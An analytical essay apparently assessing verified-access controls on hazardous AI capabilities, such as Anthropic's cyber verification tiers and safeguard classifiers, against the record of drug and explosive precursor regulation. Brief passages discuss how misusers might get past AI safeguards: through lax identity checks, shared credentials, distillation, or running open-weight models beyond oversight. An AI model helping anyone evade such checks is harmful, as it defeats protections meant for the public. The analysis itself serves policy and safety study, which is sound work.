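# Verified access to hazardous AI capabilities, judged by the record of precursor chemical controls

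## What would it mean to control access to an AI capability like a precursor chemical?

A precursor is a chemical with lawful uses that is also an ingredient of a drug, an explosive or a chemical weapon. Governments ban few precursors outright. For most, the law specifies who may buy them, at what concentration, and what sellers must ask, record and report. In 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI apply comparable checks to customers who want their models' full help with computer security work, and Anthropic has extended this approach to biology. Chemical controls have existed for decades, so their results offer some evidence of what such checks achieve and what burdens they impose.

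*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) likens AI chips to the precursors of chemical weapons, and misuse filters at AI companies to the screening of orders by DNA suppliers. The comparison here is narrower. The controlled item is the capability itself, meaning what a model will do for a given user.

### One purchase and one request

Suppose a furniture restorer in the European Union orders hydrogen peroxide to bleach oak, at a higher strength than ordinary shops sell. Bomb-makers have used the same chemical. The sale falls under *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), a law on the ingredients of homemade explosives. In explaining the law, the European Commission cites attacks including those in Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016, where terrorists used such explosives.

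The seller first checks the list. Anyone may buy hydrogen peroxide at up to 12% by weight. Above that, members of the public may have it only with a licence, if their country issues them, and only up to 35%. A restorer buying for a trade needs no licence, but the seller must ask for proof of identity of the person acting for the business, the trade and the company's name, address and registration number, and the intended use. On a template set out in the law, the customer writes down the product, amount, concentration and use, and signs a promise to use it for nothing else. A signed statement of who will use a product and for what is called an end-use certificate.

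The seller then judges whether the use fits the buyer's trade. Bleaching oak, for example, is a plausible use for a furniture restorer but not for a translation agency. The seller keeps the papers on file for 18 months, where inspectors and police can see them. For a year, the seller can skip the questions on repeat orders that resemble the earlier ones.

A seller may turn away a customer who cannot explain what the chemical is for, asks for an odd quantity, refuses to show identification or insists on paying a large sum in cash. Whether or not the sale goes ahead, the seller must report the suspicious order or payment to a national contact point within 24 hours. This is called a suspicious-transaction report. Each member state sets the penalties for sellers who ignore the rules.

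A hobbyist would need the licence. The issuing authority weighs the applicant's need, whether a weaker product would do, any criminal convictions and the storage arrangements. The licence lasts at most three years, and the seller writes the amount of each purchase on it.

Suppose a hospital group employs a red team, staff who attack their own employer's systems to find weaknesses. The team asks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw in the hospital's network. A criminal might type the same words. A safeguard classifier, an automated filter that blocks hazardous requests to a model or hazardous answers from it, stops the request.

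The team can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The applicant shows a government photo ID, and the hospital group gives its legal name, address and business registration number. The team describes its work, names its lead, gives its approximate headcount, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. It also supplies evidence that it has a working security programme and the necessary skills, such as professional certificates. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks. Approval gives up to 75 people access to the middle of three tiers.

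The filter now allows most of the work this tier covers, though Anthropic warns that it will still block some. Extortion and any request with a stated malicious intent remain forbidden at every tier. Most members must accept data retention, which means the provider keeps their exchanges so that it can find misuse later. Human reviewers check what automated systems flag, and the company can narrow or withdraw access when it sees a violation.

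### The seven parts of a controlled-access regime

Both procedures have the same seven parts, which banks also use. The central duty, know-your-customer (KYC), takes its name from banking. It requires a seller to establish who a customer is, and often why they want the product, before serving them. In the table, the chemical column follows the EU law on explosives and the AI column follows Anthropic's programme.

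| Part | Chemicals | Banking | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of what is controlled | Nine restricted substances and nine reportable ones, as adopted in 2019 | Regulated services; lists of people and firms under sanctions | Topics that the classifier watches for, such as cyberattack and biology |
| Threshold | Concentration by weight | Size of a payment; for cash in the United States, long $10,000 | Access tier, from defensive work up to attacks on critical systems |
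| Identity check | Proof of identity, company registration | Identity documents, owners of a company | Photo ID, business registration |
| Declared purpose | Signed statement of use | Expected use of the account, source of funds | Description of the security work |
| Records | 18 months | Typically five years | 30 days for the strongest models, in most cases |
| Suspicious-transaction reports | To a national contact point within 24 hours | To a government financial intelligence unit | Automated flags that human reviewers examine |
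| Penalties | Set by each member state | Fines, prosecution, loss of licence | Loss of access |

In chemical law, scheduling a substance means placing it on a legal list that sets how strictly its sale is controlled. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, schedules precursors as well as finished agents. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) takes this as evidence that experts can break a dangerous capability into components and grade each one, and proposes that they do the same for biological knowledge. Wybitul concedes that some harmful projects may be hard to divide this way, because every component is also needed for harmless work.

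Thresholds are harder to transfer to AI. A laboratory can measure the concentration of an acid, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists the lack of standard capability thresholds among the gaps in current practice. Purpose is hard to verify in both fields. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests how well models refuse dangerous biology requests, warns that a provider can check identity more easily than intent. A seller can compare a signed declaration of purpose with the customer's trade, and a prosecutor can later use it as evidence of a false statement, but a dishonest customer can still sign one.

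Chemical and AI controls differ most in the bottom two rows. A chemical seller reports to a public authority, which can in principle connect the report with those from other shops, whereas an AI provider initially handles its own flags. The penalty in the AI column rests on a contract, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* records that no binding verification regime exists for access to models.

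### Dual use

These controls exist because the same product can be used for good or harm, a property called dual use. A ban does little harm when a substance has almost no lawful use. The European Union imposed such a ban when it stopped licensing four chlorates and perchlorates for the general public, on the ground that private citizens had no legitimate use for them. For other substances, it weighs the threat, the volume of trade, and whether the chemical can still do its ordinary job at a concentration that makes it much less useful for explosives. Hydrogen peroxide can, which is why its limit is 12%.

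The AI capabilities at issue are finding and exploiting software flaws, and advanced biology and chemistry. Anthropic reports that in its own tests, one of its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing the harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into cells. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Removing it from every model would deny it to gene therapy researchers, and broad suppression of this kind could impede medicine, public health and defensive research, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). Offering it to everyone would give attackers help that they could not get from a search engine.

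A filter that reads only the text of a request cannot reliably tell whether the user's purpose is legitimate. Wybitul gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs the answer, but someone who wants to cause harm might need it too. Any filter will therefore make some false refusals (blocking legitimate requests or rejecting legitimate applicants) and let some harmful requests through. Users can explain their purpose in the chat, but anyone can invent an explanation. Wybitul proposes tiered verification, in which stronger proof of identity and purpose unlocks more hazardous capabilities. An identity document, at a cost of under $2 per user, might unlock a moderate tier, and a biosafety certificate a higher one.

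Wybitul's argument is stronger for requests that the filter already refuses than for those that models now answer freely. When a request is already refused, offering verification can only help honest users, provided that the check is strict enough to keep out nearly all adversaries. A lax check would give adversaries answers that the filter had withheld from everyone. For requests that are now answered freely, verification adds a burden. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, not far above the 0.5% or so that one existing filter refuses by mistake. But that is a share of all users' queries, and the rule could cover most of what a microbiologist asks.

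Verification also requires a provider between the user and the model. When a developer serves a model from its own computers, it sees each request and can block it, log it or close the account. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two names. Fable, which has strong cyber and biology safeguards, is for everyone, and Mythos is for organisations that the company has approved. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, the numbers that training produces, and run the model without the developer's oversight. None of the seven parts applies to a user who has the file. Capabilities can also move from a provider's model to an open-weight one by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic also uses its classifiers to look for distillation attempts.

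### Four kinds of misuser

How much a regime prevents depends heavily on who is trying to get past it.

Identity checks and questions about purpose probably work best against a lone novice, who has intent but little skill and no professional standing. The novice has no business to name and may not know what a normal order looks like, and the warning signs in the EU law (vagueness about the use, unfamiliarity with it, unusual quantities) fit this customer well. A capable model may also matter most to the novice, because it supplies the missing skill.

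Organised groups, such as criminal gangs and terrorist organisations, have the money and time to send a plausible buyer or change their method. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), written for the US government, gives the example of the Provisional Irish Republican Army, which responded to controls on individual chemicals by changing tactics and kept causing damage. Computer crime is often motivated by profit, and Anthropic expects people who could earn money from cyberattacks to work hard at defeating its safeguards. It does not expect to stop every bypass, but says it aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. Against organised groups, records and reports therefore matter more than any single check before access is granted.

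A large state's weapons programme can make its own ingredients, train its own models or try to steal someone else's, so customer checks do little to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore rely on deterrence between the great powers and reserve access controls for "rogue actors", which they define to include small pariah states as well as terrorists. A poor state that must buy abroad is more like the organised group, and export rules and end-use certificates apply to it. Theft requires a separate defence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes protecting a model's parameters from restricting its use to vetted people.

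Credentialed insiders pass every check without deception because their licence or job is real. Their misuse is a form of diversion, in which a lawfully sold product reaches an unlawful user or use. The remaining safeguards are monitoring after the sale and limits on how much any one person can access. When a chemical seller's staff use precursors privately, the European Union holds them to the same rules as the public. Anthropic requires background checks and organisation-controlled devices for its higher tiers and caps the number of users. Careless insiders can cause the same diversion as malicious ones, for example by sharing credentials, which *BioTIER* lists as one of the obstacles to vetted access in biology.

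### Two tests

The first test of any control regime is whether it reduced misuse after accounting for displacement, which occurs when a blocked user switches to another supplier, substance, method or model. Suppose a rule blocks 100 would-be attackers and 70 of them find a substitute that works equally well. The rule has prevented 30 attempts, though its administrators will count 100. If the substitute were instead weaker, the rule would also reduce the harm from the other 70, but a deadlier substitute might increase the total harm.

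Official statistics seldom measure whether precursor controls reduce bombings. EU governments must report how many suspicious transactions, licences and inspections they recorded each year, but these figures only measure activity. The National Academies found preliminary evidence that European controls had reduced the amount of precursors on the market and helped investigators, which is encouraging but doesn't show that bombings fell. The National Academies also noted that a substantial majority of explosives incidents in the United States involved commercial explosives, gunpowder-type propellants or firework filler, which even perfect precursor controls would not have affected.

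The second test is what legitimate users lost. The same study compared a ban, a licence, a register of purchases, and a package of training and outreach added to existing rules. No option was best on every measure, since the stricter ones might keep more chemicals from attackers but also risked more lost sales and more displacement. In AI, filters can interrupt legitimate work. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes on harmless requests, and they diverted most biology and chemistry questions to a less capable model. Credential checks can also exclude legitimate users because, as Wybitul points out, some countries have no equivalent of the certificates a provider might ask for. Wybitul adds that tying real names to requests creates a risk of surveillance. Providers have no record of researchers who give up before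 applying, so this loss is easy to undercount.

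## Did precursor controls reduce illegal drug production?

Researchers have studied drug precursors more closely than most other controlled ingredients, so drugs are a good test for displacement. In *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, Giommoni, Jepsen and Murray (2025) reviewed 26 studies of 37 interventions, ranging from national laws to the closure of single companies. They judged 14 interventions effective and 23 ineffective. The biggest successes deprived large producers of an ingredient that was hard to replace. Most of the effects faded within months or a few years. In the United States, identity checks and purchase limits at pharmacies closed many small laboratories but did not measurably reduce methamphetamine use.

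### From the treaty to the pharmacy counter

The international rules come from Article 12 of the 1988 United Nations Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances. The convention sorts chemicals into two tables. Table I consists mainly of precursors in the strict sense, which become part of the drug, and Table II mainly of solvents, acids and other processing aids. Member governments must monitor the manufacture and trade of the chemicals in both tables and watch for suspicious orders. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a panel of independent experts, assesses proposed additions, and the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs then votes on them.

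For Table I chemicals, the exporting country must also notify the importing country before each shipment leaves, if the importing country has asked for such notices. Each notice names the seller, the buyer, the chemical, the quantity and the expected date and point of entry. Officials in the importing country can then find out whether the buyer exists and has a plausible need, and object if not. Since 2006 governments have exchanged these notices through an online system that the INCB runs. The notices help only when someone in the importing country checks them, and they cover only chemicals that are already on the list.

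The United States has its own two lists. Companies that handle List I chemicals, the more important ingredients, must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), keep records and report suspicious orders. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) describes how Congress extended these rules to methamphetamine ingredients in stages. A 1988 act covered bulk powders of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, the drug's critical precursors at the time, but not finished medicines containing them. A 1993 act added ephedrine tablets. Laws passed in 1996 and 2000 tightened the rules on selling other such medicines but exempted one kind of packaging. After each change, producers moved to whatever form was still unregulated, and many ended up using ordinary cold medicine.

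The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 restricted the sale of cold medicine. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Methamphetamine*, President George W. Bush signed it in March 2006 as part of a renewal of the PATRIOT Act. Pharmacies must keep the products behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Buyers must show photo identification and sign a logbook that records their name and address and the time, product and amount of the sale. Nobody may buy more than 3.6 grams of the active ingredient in a day or 9 grams in 30 days. Unlike the European law on explosives ingredients, the act does not require buyers to state their purpose. Such a statement would be of little use because anyone with a cold might want the product.

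### Cutting off large producers

Making ephedrine or pseudoephedrine takes a large industrial plant. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* reported nine such factories worldwide. A criminal group could set up a methamphetamine laboratory fairly easily, but it could not make its own ephedrine, so it depended on a few suppliers.

In mid-1995 the US government shut down two large suppliers whose chemicals were reaching methamphetamine producers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, treated the sudden closure as a natural experiment and tracked monthly records before and after it. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions dropped by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, and methamphetamine use among arrestees by 55%. Felony methamphetamine arrests halved, but property and violent crime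 did not fall substantially.

The price returned to normal within four months. Purity, hospital admissions and arrests took about 18 months to return to near their earlier levels. Even so, an intervention against a handful of companies had temporarily halved hospital admissions, which few drug policies achieve.

A longer series of studies by James Cunningham, Lon-Mu Liu and their co-authors tested the federal laws one by one. Most used interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before a rule took effect and compares it with what happened afterwards. The table gives some of their results as Giommoni and colleagues report them.

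| Rule took effect | What it added | Hospital admissions in California | US methamphetamine purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Bulk powder | Down 35% | Down 17 percentage points |
| 1995 | Ephedrine tablets | Down 48%, rising again after six months | Down 68 points |
| 1996 | Ephedrine combined with other medicines | No change | No change |
| 1997 | Pseudoephedrine products | Down 53%, rising again after a year | Down 29 points |

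The 1996 rule probably failed because large producers made little use of the products it covered. After the 1995 and 1997 rules, methamphetamine arrests in California fell by more than half each time, while arrests for marijuana, heroin and cocaine did not change, so a general decline in policing is unlikely to explain the drops.

In 1995 the tablet rule took effect within months of the closure of the two suppliers. Studies of each found that purity fell by about 70 points, so they were almost certainly measuring the same collapse. Giommoni and colleagues count the rule and the closure as separate successes, so their total of 14 somewhat overstates the number of independent successes. An earlier review, *A systematic review of methamphetamine precursor regulations* (McKetin, Sutherland and colleagues, 2011), covered ten studies and 15 interventions, and found that two of the largest effects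 followed the closure of companies that were diverting chemicals. The second closure was in Mexico in 2007. Giommoni and colleagues report that treatment admissions for methamphetamine then fell by 56% in Mexico and voluntary admissions by 48% in Texas, with effects lasting into 2008.

It is hard to say how much paperwork achieves without enforcement, because none of the 26 studies examines in depth how strictly officials enforced the rules. Giommoni and colleagues note that nearly all the studies treat each law as a single package, so nobody knows whether registration, record-keeping or inspection produced the effects. Seven of the studies also had a high risk that some other event had influenced the results.

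Heroin and cocaine producers seem to have found it harder to adapt. After the 1989 rules, the US price of heroin rose by 93% and its purity fell by 40%, and the disruption lasted two to five years. A 2006 rule on a chemical used to process cocaine had a larger apparent effect. The price of cocaine doubled, the share of Americans who had used it in the past year fell by 32%, and there was little sign of recovery seven years later. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that coca and opium processors have fewer substitute chemicals and cannot easily move.

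The cocaine result is surprising enough to doubt. Midgette and Reuter (2024) attribute the fall in American cocaine use to weaker demand, perhaps because methamphetamine had become cheaper. But weaker demand alone would not normally double the price, so their account does not fit all the evidence either. Giommoni and colleagues propose a good test. Other countries also buy South American cocaine, so a real shortage of the chemical should have affected their markets too.

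### Checks on ordinary buyers

The pharmacy rules are closer to the identity checks that AI companies now use, because they apply to large numbers of customers who are nearly all honest. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine or ephedrine, before the federal act set a minimum for the whole country. The states acted at different times, which allowed Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg to compare states that had a rule with states that did not yet have one. Their basic model, for state *s* in month *t*, is:

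Y(s,t) = β × OTC(s,t) + α(s) + γ(t) + ε(s,t)

Y is an outcome, such as the number of laboratories that police discovered. OTC changes from 0 to 1 when the state's over-the-counter rule begins. α captures lasting differences between states, γ captures nationwide changes in that month, and ε is everything left over. The estimate of interest is β, the effect of the rule. The comparison would be misleading if states had adopted the rule just as their laboratory numbers were about to change direction, but there was no distinct trend in the year before each rule.

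The rules reduced laboratory discoveries by 36%, or about five a month in a state that had averaged 14. The effect was largest, at 54%, for laboratories that could make two to eight ounces at a time. The estimated 22% fall for the largest laboratories was not statistically significant. Dobkin and colleagues estimate that production capacity within a state fell by about a quarter. The rules may have reduced the actual number of laboratories slightly more than the number discovered, because some police departments used the logbooks to find suspects and so probably discovered a larger share of the remaining laboratories.

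Methamphetamine users seem to have noticed little change. Estimates of the change in average price ranged from a fall of $1.83 to a rise of $2.89 per gram, depending on the version of the model, from a base of $49. Purity, if anything, rose. Positive drug tests among workers and hospital patients did not fall, and neither did drug arrests. Drug tests show only whether someone has used the drug in the past few days, so they would barely detect users halving their intake. But the price did not rise, as it should have if the drug had become scarce.

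Closing small laboratories still had some benefit, because they catch fire and leave toxic waste behind. But Giommoni and colleagues also report one study in which larceny, burglary and aggravated assault each rose by about 3% after the state rules.

Two states, Oregon in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010, went further by requiring a prescription for pseudoephedrine. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (a different Cunningham from the author of the time series) compared Mississippi with a statistical stand-in built from other states. They estimate that the rule eliminated 2,291 small laboratories in two years, a 65% reduction, but had no effect on the price of methamphetamine.

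It is unclear how much Oregon's prescription rule reduced the number of drug laboratories. According to the magazine Reason, reporting a study by Oregon's Cascade Policy Institute, the state's laboratory incidents fell from 467 in 2004 to 12 in 2010. But most of the fall came before the rule, and incidents also fell by about 90% in neighbouring Washington, which had no such rule. The time-series study in Giommoni and colleagues' review found no further effect from the prescription requirement, perhaps because Oregon had few laboratories left by then. *Drug Control* (2013), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, concluded more favourably that prescription rules appeared to have contributed to the decline in laboratories.

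Several states tried a less intrusive method, linking pharmacies electronically so that a customer who had reached the limit in one shop could not buy more in another. The GAO found that these systems helped to enforce the limits but had not reduced the number of laboratories. A limit on each buyer does not stop a group from dividing its purchases among many people. The Australian state of Queensland introduced a similar system in 2005. Laboratory detections there had been falling gradually, but they rose once 90% of pharmacies had joined. The rise gives little support to the idea that tracking reduced production. It also does not show that tracking made the problem worse, since Giommoni and colleagues list several possible reasons for it, including changes in policing and production methods.

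### Where production went

Mexico supplied much of what the American laboratories no longer made. The DEA had estimated that the smaller domestic laboratories accounted for 35% of US consumption in 2004, and that 53% probably came across the southwestern border. A pharmacy rule that stopped all of those smaller laboratories would still have left most of the supply in place.

A 2023 study by Freylejer and Orr, summarised by Giommoni and colleagues, estimates that state controls raised the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States by between 114% and 190%, enough to more than double its price if buyers had had no other source. But the share of the drug that came from Mexico rose from around 60% to between 75% and 85% in areas near the border, and from 40% to between 60% and 75% in the areas farthest away. Competition from Mexican producers, whom the controls did not reach, cancelled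 62% to 83% of the price rise that the controls would otherwise have caused.

Displacement could also run the other way. When Mexico restricted imports of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in 2008 and 2009, small laboratories in the United States became more active again. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) examines a tightening of Czech pharmacy rules that took effect in 2009. The tighter rules may have mainly removed amateur producers. According to Giommoni and colleagues, arrests and non-fatal poisonings did not fall, and production may have passed to more organised groups that bought medicines in neighbouring countries with looser rules.

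The other response was to change ingredients. As pseudoephedrine became harder to obtain in bulk, Mexican producers turned to methods that did not need it. Giommoni and colleagues describe two newer forms of substitution. A pre-precursor is a chemical from which a producer can make the controlled precursor. A designer precursor is a chemical developed to fall outside the legal definition, often with no legitimate use. When the list names individual substances, regulators must restart the listing process after each such change.

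The long-run outcome for methamphetamine is poor. Use declined in the mid-2000s as the ingredients became harder to get, but *Evaluation of Amphetamine-Related Hospitalizations and Associated Clinical Outcomes and Costs* reports that US deaths from psychostimulants increased by more than 250% between 2008 and 2015, alongside growing supplies of cheap, high-purity methamphetamine. Laboratory-tested methamphetamine from 2022 federal trafficking cases was more than 90% pure on average, about as pure as before the 1995 shortage. More recent prices are hard to establish because the DEA stopped giving outside analysts its detailed price and purity data in 2017 (Midgette and Reuter, 2026, *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*). Stimulant deaths without fentanyl have continued to increase since 2018.

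### Fentanyl and the dispute over China

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid so strong that a small dosing error can kill. Most of the illegal fentanyl in the United States comes from Mexico, where criminal groups make it from chemicals that Chinese companies supply. The UN commission added two fentanyl precursors to Table I in 2017, three more in 2022 and another two in 2024, as producers switched from one precursor to the next.

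US overdose deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl and related drugs, then fell to about 37,400 in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer*. That is 52% below the peak of 77,700 in the year to June 2023. If precursor controls caused much of this decline, it would be their greatest success by far. No study of fentanyl met the standards of Giommoni and colleagues' review, so the argument that they did rests on newer and less settled evidence.

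Vangelov and colleagues (2026) make the case for a supply shock in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, published in *Science*. They combined US and Canadian government data with Reddit discussions among drug users. Fentanyl purity and seizures fell, and complaints of shortage rose, at around the time that deaths began to drop. In an earlier analysis, *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*, Vangelov and Reuter counted the threads on one fentanyl forum that used the word "drought". It appeared in 18 of 13,682 threads between January 2020 and June 2023, and in 143 of 3,993 over the following 16 months, about 27 times as often.

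Canada is central to the argument that the shock began in China, because its deaths fell roughly in parallel with those in the United States despite very different drug policies. *What Drove Down America's Fentanyl Deaths?* (2026), by co-authors of the *Science* paper, sets out the reasoning. Canadian producers make fentanyl at home, while Americans import most of theirs from Mexico, so a raid on a Mexican cartel or a tighter US border would not explain a shortage in both countries. But Canadian and Mexican producers both depend on Chinese precursors. The DEA's 2025 threat assessment adds some support, reporting that purity fell throughout 2024 and that many Mexican producers had trouble obtaining key chemicals. The agency also found a lethal dose in 29% of the pills it seized in fiscal year 2025, down from 76% two years earlier, according to the Kiowa County Press' *Drop in opioid overdose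 deaths nears 50 percent since 2023*.

The main difficulty is timing. Deaths began to fall in mid-2023, but according to War on the Rocks, China resumed some cooperation with the United States on precursors only in late 2023. It did not control the three chemicals that the UN had listed in 2022 until September 2024, and Presidents Trump and Xi did not reach an agreement on fentanyl-related exports until October 2025. Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution and other critics doubt that China took effective action before June 2023. China could have quietly taken enforcement action against particular companies before the public measures, but nobody has documented enough of this to settle the matter.

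Others question how much of the decline in deaths a fentanyl shortage explains, whatever caused the shortage. Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, repeated an earlier analysis of purity and deaths region by region. In most regions, purity did not track deaths while purity was rising. When both later fell, deaths correlated just as well with unrelated economic indicators that followed the same path. They conclude that national purity alone does not sufficiently explain the decline. Another 2026 study, summarised by the Drug Free America Foundation, found that fentanyl's share of drug seizures fell from about 29% to 23%, and that this fall accounted for only about 9% of the drop in deaths. That share is a weak measure of supply, however, since fentanyl could become much scarcer or weaker and still make up the same share of seizures.

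The rival explanations also have problems. Midgette and Reuter (Reuter also worked on the *Science* paper) find that neither wider access to naloxone, which reverses overdoses, nor looser rules for prescribing buprenorphine, a treatment for addiction, was a large enough change to explain the fall in deaths. They give more weight to xylazine, an animal sedative that dealers mix into fentanyl and that frightens some users into taking less. According to the Cato Institute, the epidemiologists Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal see the fall partly as a return to the long-term trend after the pandemic, which may have brought forward the deaths of the most vulnerable users. The *Science* co-authors reply that the decline started well after lockdowns had ended and continued for two years.

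In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Liu (2026) cautioned that the evidence does not prove that China reduced American fentanyl deaths. That seems right. Although the evidence that fentanyl became scarcer is fairly good, the evidence that Chinese precursor controls caused the scarcity is circumstantial. Even a small contribution would matter, however. Synthetic opioid deaths in 2025 were about 40,000 below the peak, so if the controls caused a tenth of that drop, they prevented about 4,000 deaths that year.

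Past experience suggests that any such gain may not last. Producers can look for chemicals in India and elsewhere, or switch to nitazenes, a different family of synthetic opioids made from other ingredients. The University of Maryland's *New Study Finds Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Linked to Recent Drop* notes that the decline has lasted longer than many experts would have expected. But a Brookings call for a new treaty on synthetic drugs reports that the decline already appears to be slowing.

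### What people with colds lost

Nearly everyone who buys pseudoephedrine wants it to relieve a blocked nose. Under the federal act, these customers have to find an open pharmacy counter, show identification and sign a log, while pharmacies pay for storage, staff training and records. In Oregon and Mississippi, customers also needed a prescription, which for many people meant paying for an appointment to treat a cold. Both states ended that requirement in January 2022 and went back to over-the-counter sales with identity checks. By then most methamphetamine came from Mexico, so there was little local production left for the rule to prevent.

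The larger but less visible loss came from reformulated cold remedies. As the restrictions spread, manufacturers switched well-known brands to phenylephrine, which cannot be used to make methamphetamine and could therefore stay on open shelves. Taken by mouth, phenylephrine appears not to relieve a blocked nose, because the gut breaks down most of the dose before it reaches the bloodstream. In September 2023, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted 16 to 0 that the oral form does not work at the standard dose, and in November 2024 the FDA proposed removing it from over-the-counter products. In 2022, Americans had spent about $1.8 billion on some 242 million packages containing phenylephrine.

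None of the evaluations of the pharmacy rules counted this harm to customers. Counting refused sales would not capture it either, because these customers were never refused. They bought the product that was easier to get, and many had no way of knowing it was worse.

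## Did controls on bomb and poison ingredients stop attacks?

Controls on explosive and poison ingredients have helped expose several plots and made some chemicals harder to buy. But no study has shown that they reduced the number of attacks, and groups determined to keep bombing found other ingredients. Any effect on attacks is also harder to detect than the effect of controls on drug ingredients. A methamphetamine producer needs fresh ingredients every week, so a shortage soon raises the price of the drug. A bomber may need to buy only once, and there is no market price from which to judge whether bombs have become harder to make.

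### How the European rules changed

The EU's first common law on explosives precursors applied from September 2014. It barred the public from buying seven chemicals above set concentrations, but each country could make exceptions through licences or registration. Under registration, the buyer showed identification and the shop recorded the sale. Eleven other chemicals stayed on open sale, but sellers had to report suspicious purchases. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) counted 12 countries that banned all seven, eight that licensed all seven, and eight that used a mixture.

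Registration did little to stop attacks. Investigators often discovered after an attack that the terrorists had signed for chemicals in several places under their real names. Someone who expects to die in the attack has little reason to hide their identity, and the police can't use a register to prevent an attack if they see it only afterwards.

The 2019 law, which has applied since February 2021, abolished registration. It also added two chemicals to the restricted list: sulphuric acid, found in drain cleaners, and ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser. The public may buy sulphuric acid at up to 15%, or up to 40% with a licence. Private individuals cannot get a licence for ammonium nitrate above its limit, but farmers can still buy it as professionals. Acetone, the solvent in many nail polish removers, is reportable but not restricted. The European Union also bans members of the public from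 possessing or using restricted chemicals, so police can act against someone who has them even if they cannot find the seller.

Under the old law, some online shops sold restricted chemicals without asking who the buyer was, partly because they did not think the rules covered them. The new law explicitly covers online sellers, and according to the European Parliament's summary, the 24-hour reporting duty also applies to marketplaces that host other sellers.

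The Commission had considered a stricter option that would have imposed a complete ban on the public and used an electronic register to send every business purchase to the authorities in real time. With such a register, the authorities could spot a customer who split an order among many shops. Under the adopted law, business declarations stay with each seller, so the authorities may never connect the orders unless someone reports one.

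Another revision is under way. The European Commission asked for evidence in July 2024 and held a consultation from March to June 2025 that included questions about alternative precursors the law does not yet control. In its 2025 security strategy, the Commission promised to extend the rules to other high-risk chemicals. Its February 2026 counter-terrorism agenda still described the law as under review.

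### The unfinished American rules

The bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995 contained ammonium nitrate fertiliser that one of the conspirators had bought under a false name. In late 2007 Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to regulate sales. DHS's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* (2011) proposed that every buyer and seller register and that the government screen them against its terrorist watchlist.

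DHS never finished the rule. It published a technical study in 2019 and still listed the rule as a proposal in August 2024. Almost 18 years after Congress ordered the rule, DHS's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025) moved it to "long-term actions", a category for rules on which an agency does not expect to act within a year. The National Academies had by then criticised the design because a rule about one chemical leaves attackers free to use others.

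The other American programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), began in 2007. It required about 3,200 high-risk sites, out of roughly 45,000 chemical facilities in the country, to meet 18 security standards, including ones for fences, entry controls and staff background checks. Occupational Health & Safety's *DHS Setting Up Ammonium Nitrate Regulatory Program* (2008) notes that CFATS did not control sales or transfers. The programme protected chemicals from thieves, saboteurs and dangerous employees, but did little to stop an attacker from buying them.

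CFATS lapsed on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023), but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate. Congress had still not restored the programme when GAO published *Chemical Security* in September 2026. Site owners now decide for themselves what security they need. Active federal staff supporting the sector fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years.

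The lapse could have shown what the programme had been achieving, but the agency that ran it has never assessed the effects of losing it and no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form the GAO could review. Officials can list weaknesses that inspectors used to find, such as incomplete intrusion alarms and missing background checks, but nobody knows at how many sites security has since weakened.

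### Three buyers

In early 2011 Khalid Aldawsari, a Saudi student in Texas, ordered a chemical from Carolina Biological Supply, which sells mainly to schools and laboratories. He falsely claimed a link to a university, said he wanted the chemical for personal research off campus, and asked for delivery to a freight company. The supplier reported the order to the FBI. The freight company also alerted the police, because the order did not look commercial. Investigators found that he had been researching targets, including the Dallas home of former president George W. Bush. A jury convicted him in 2012 of attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction, and he received a life sentence.

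The questions about Aldawsari's purpose and the suspicious-transaction reports worked, although no federal rule on explosive ingredients required either company to report him. His purchases of two other ingredients in December 2010 had not raised an alarm, so the plot came to light only because he still needed a third.

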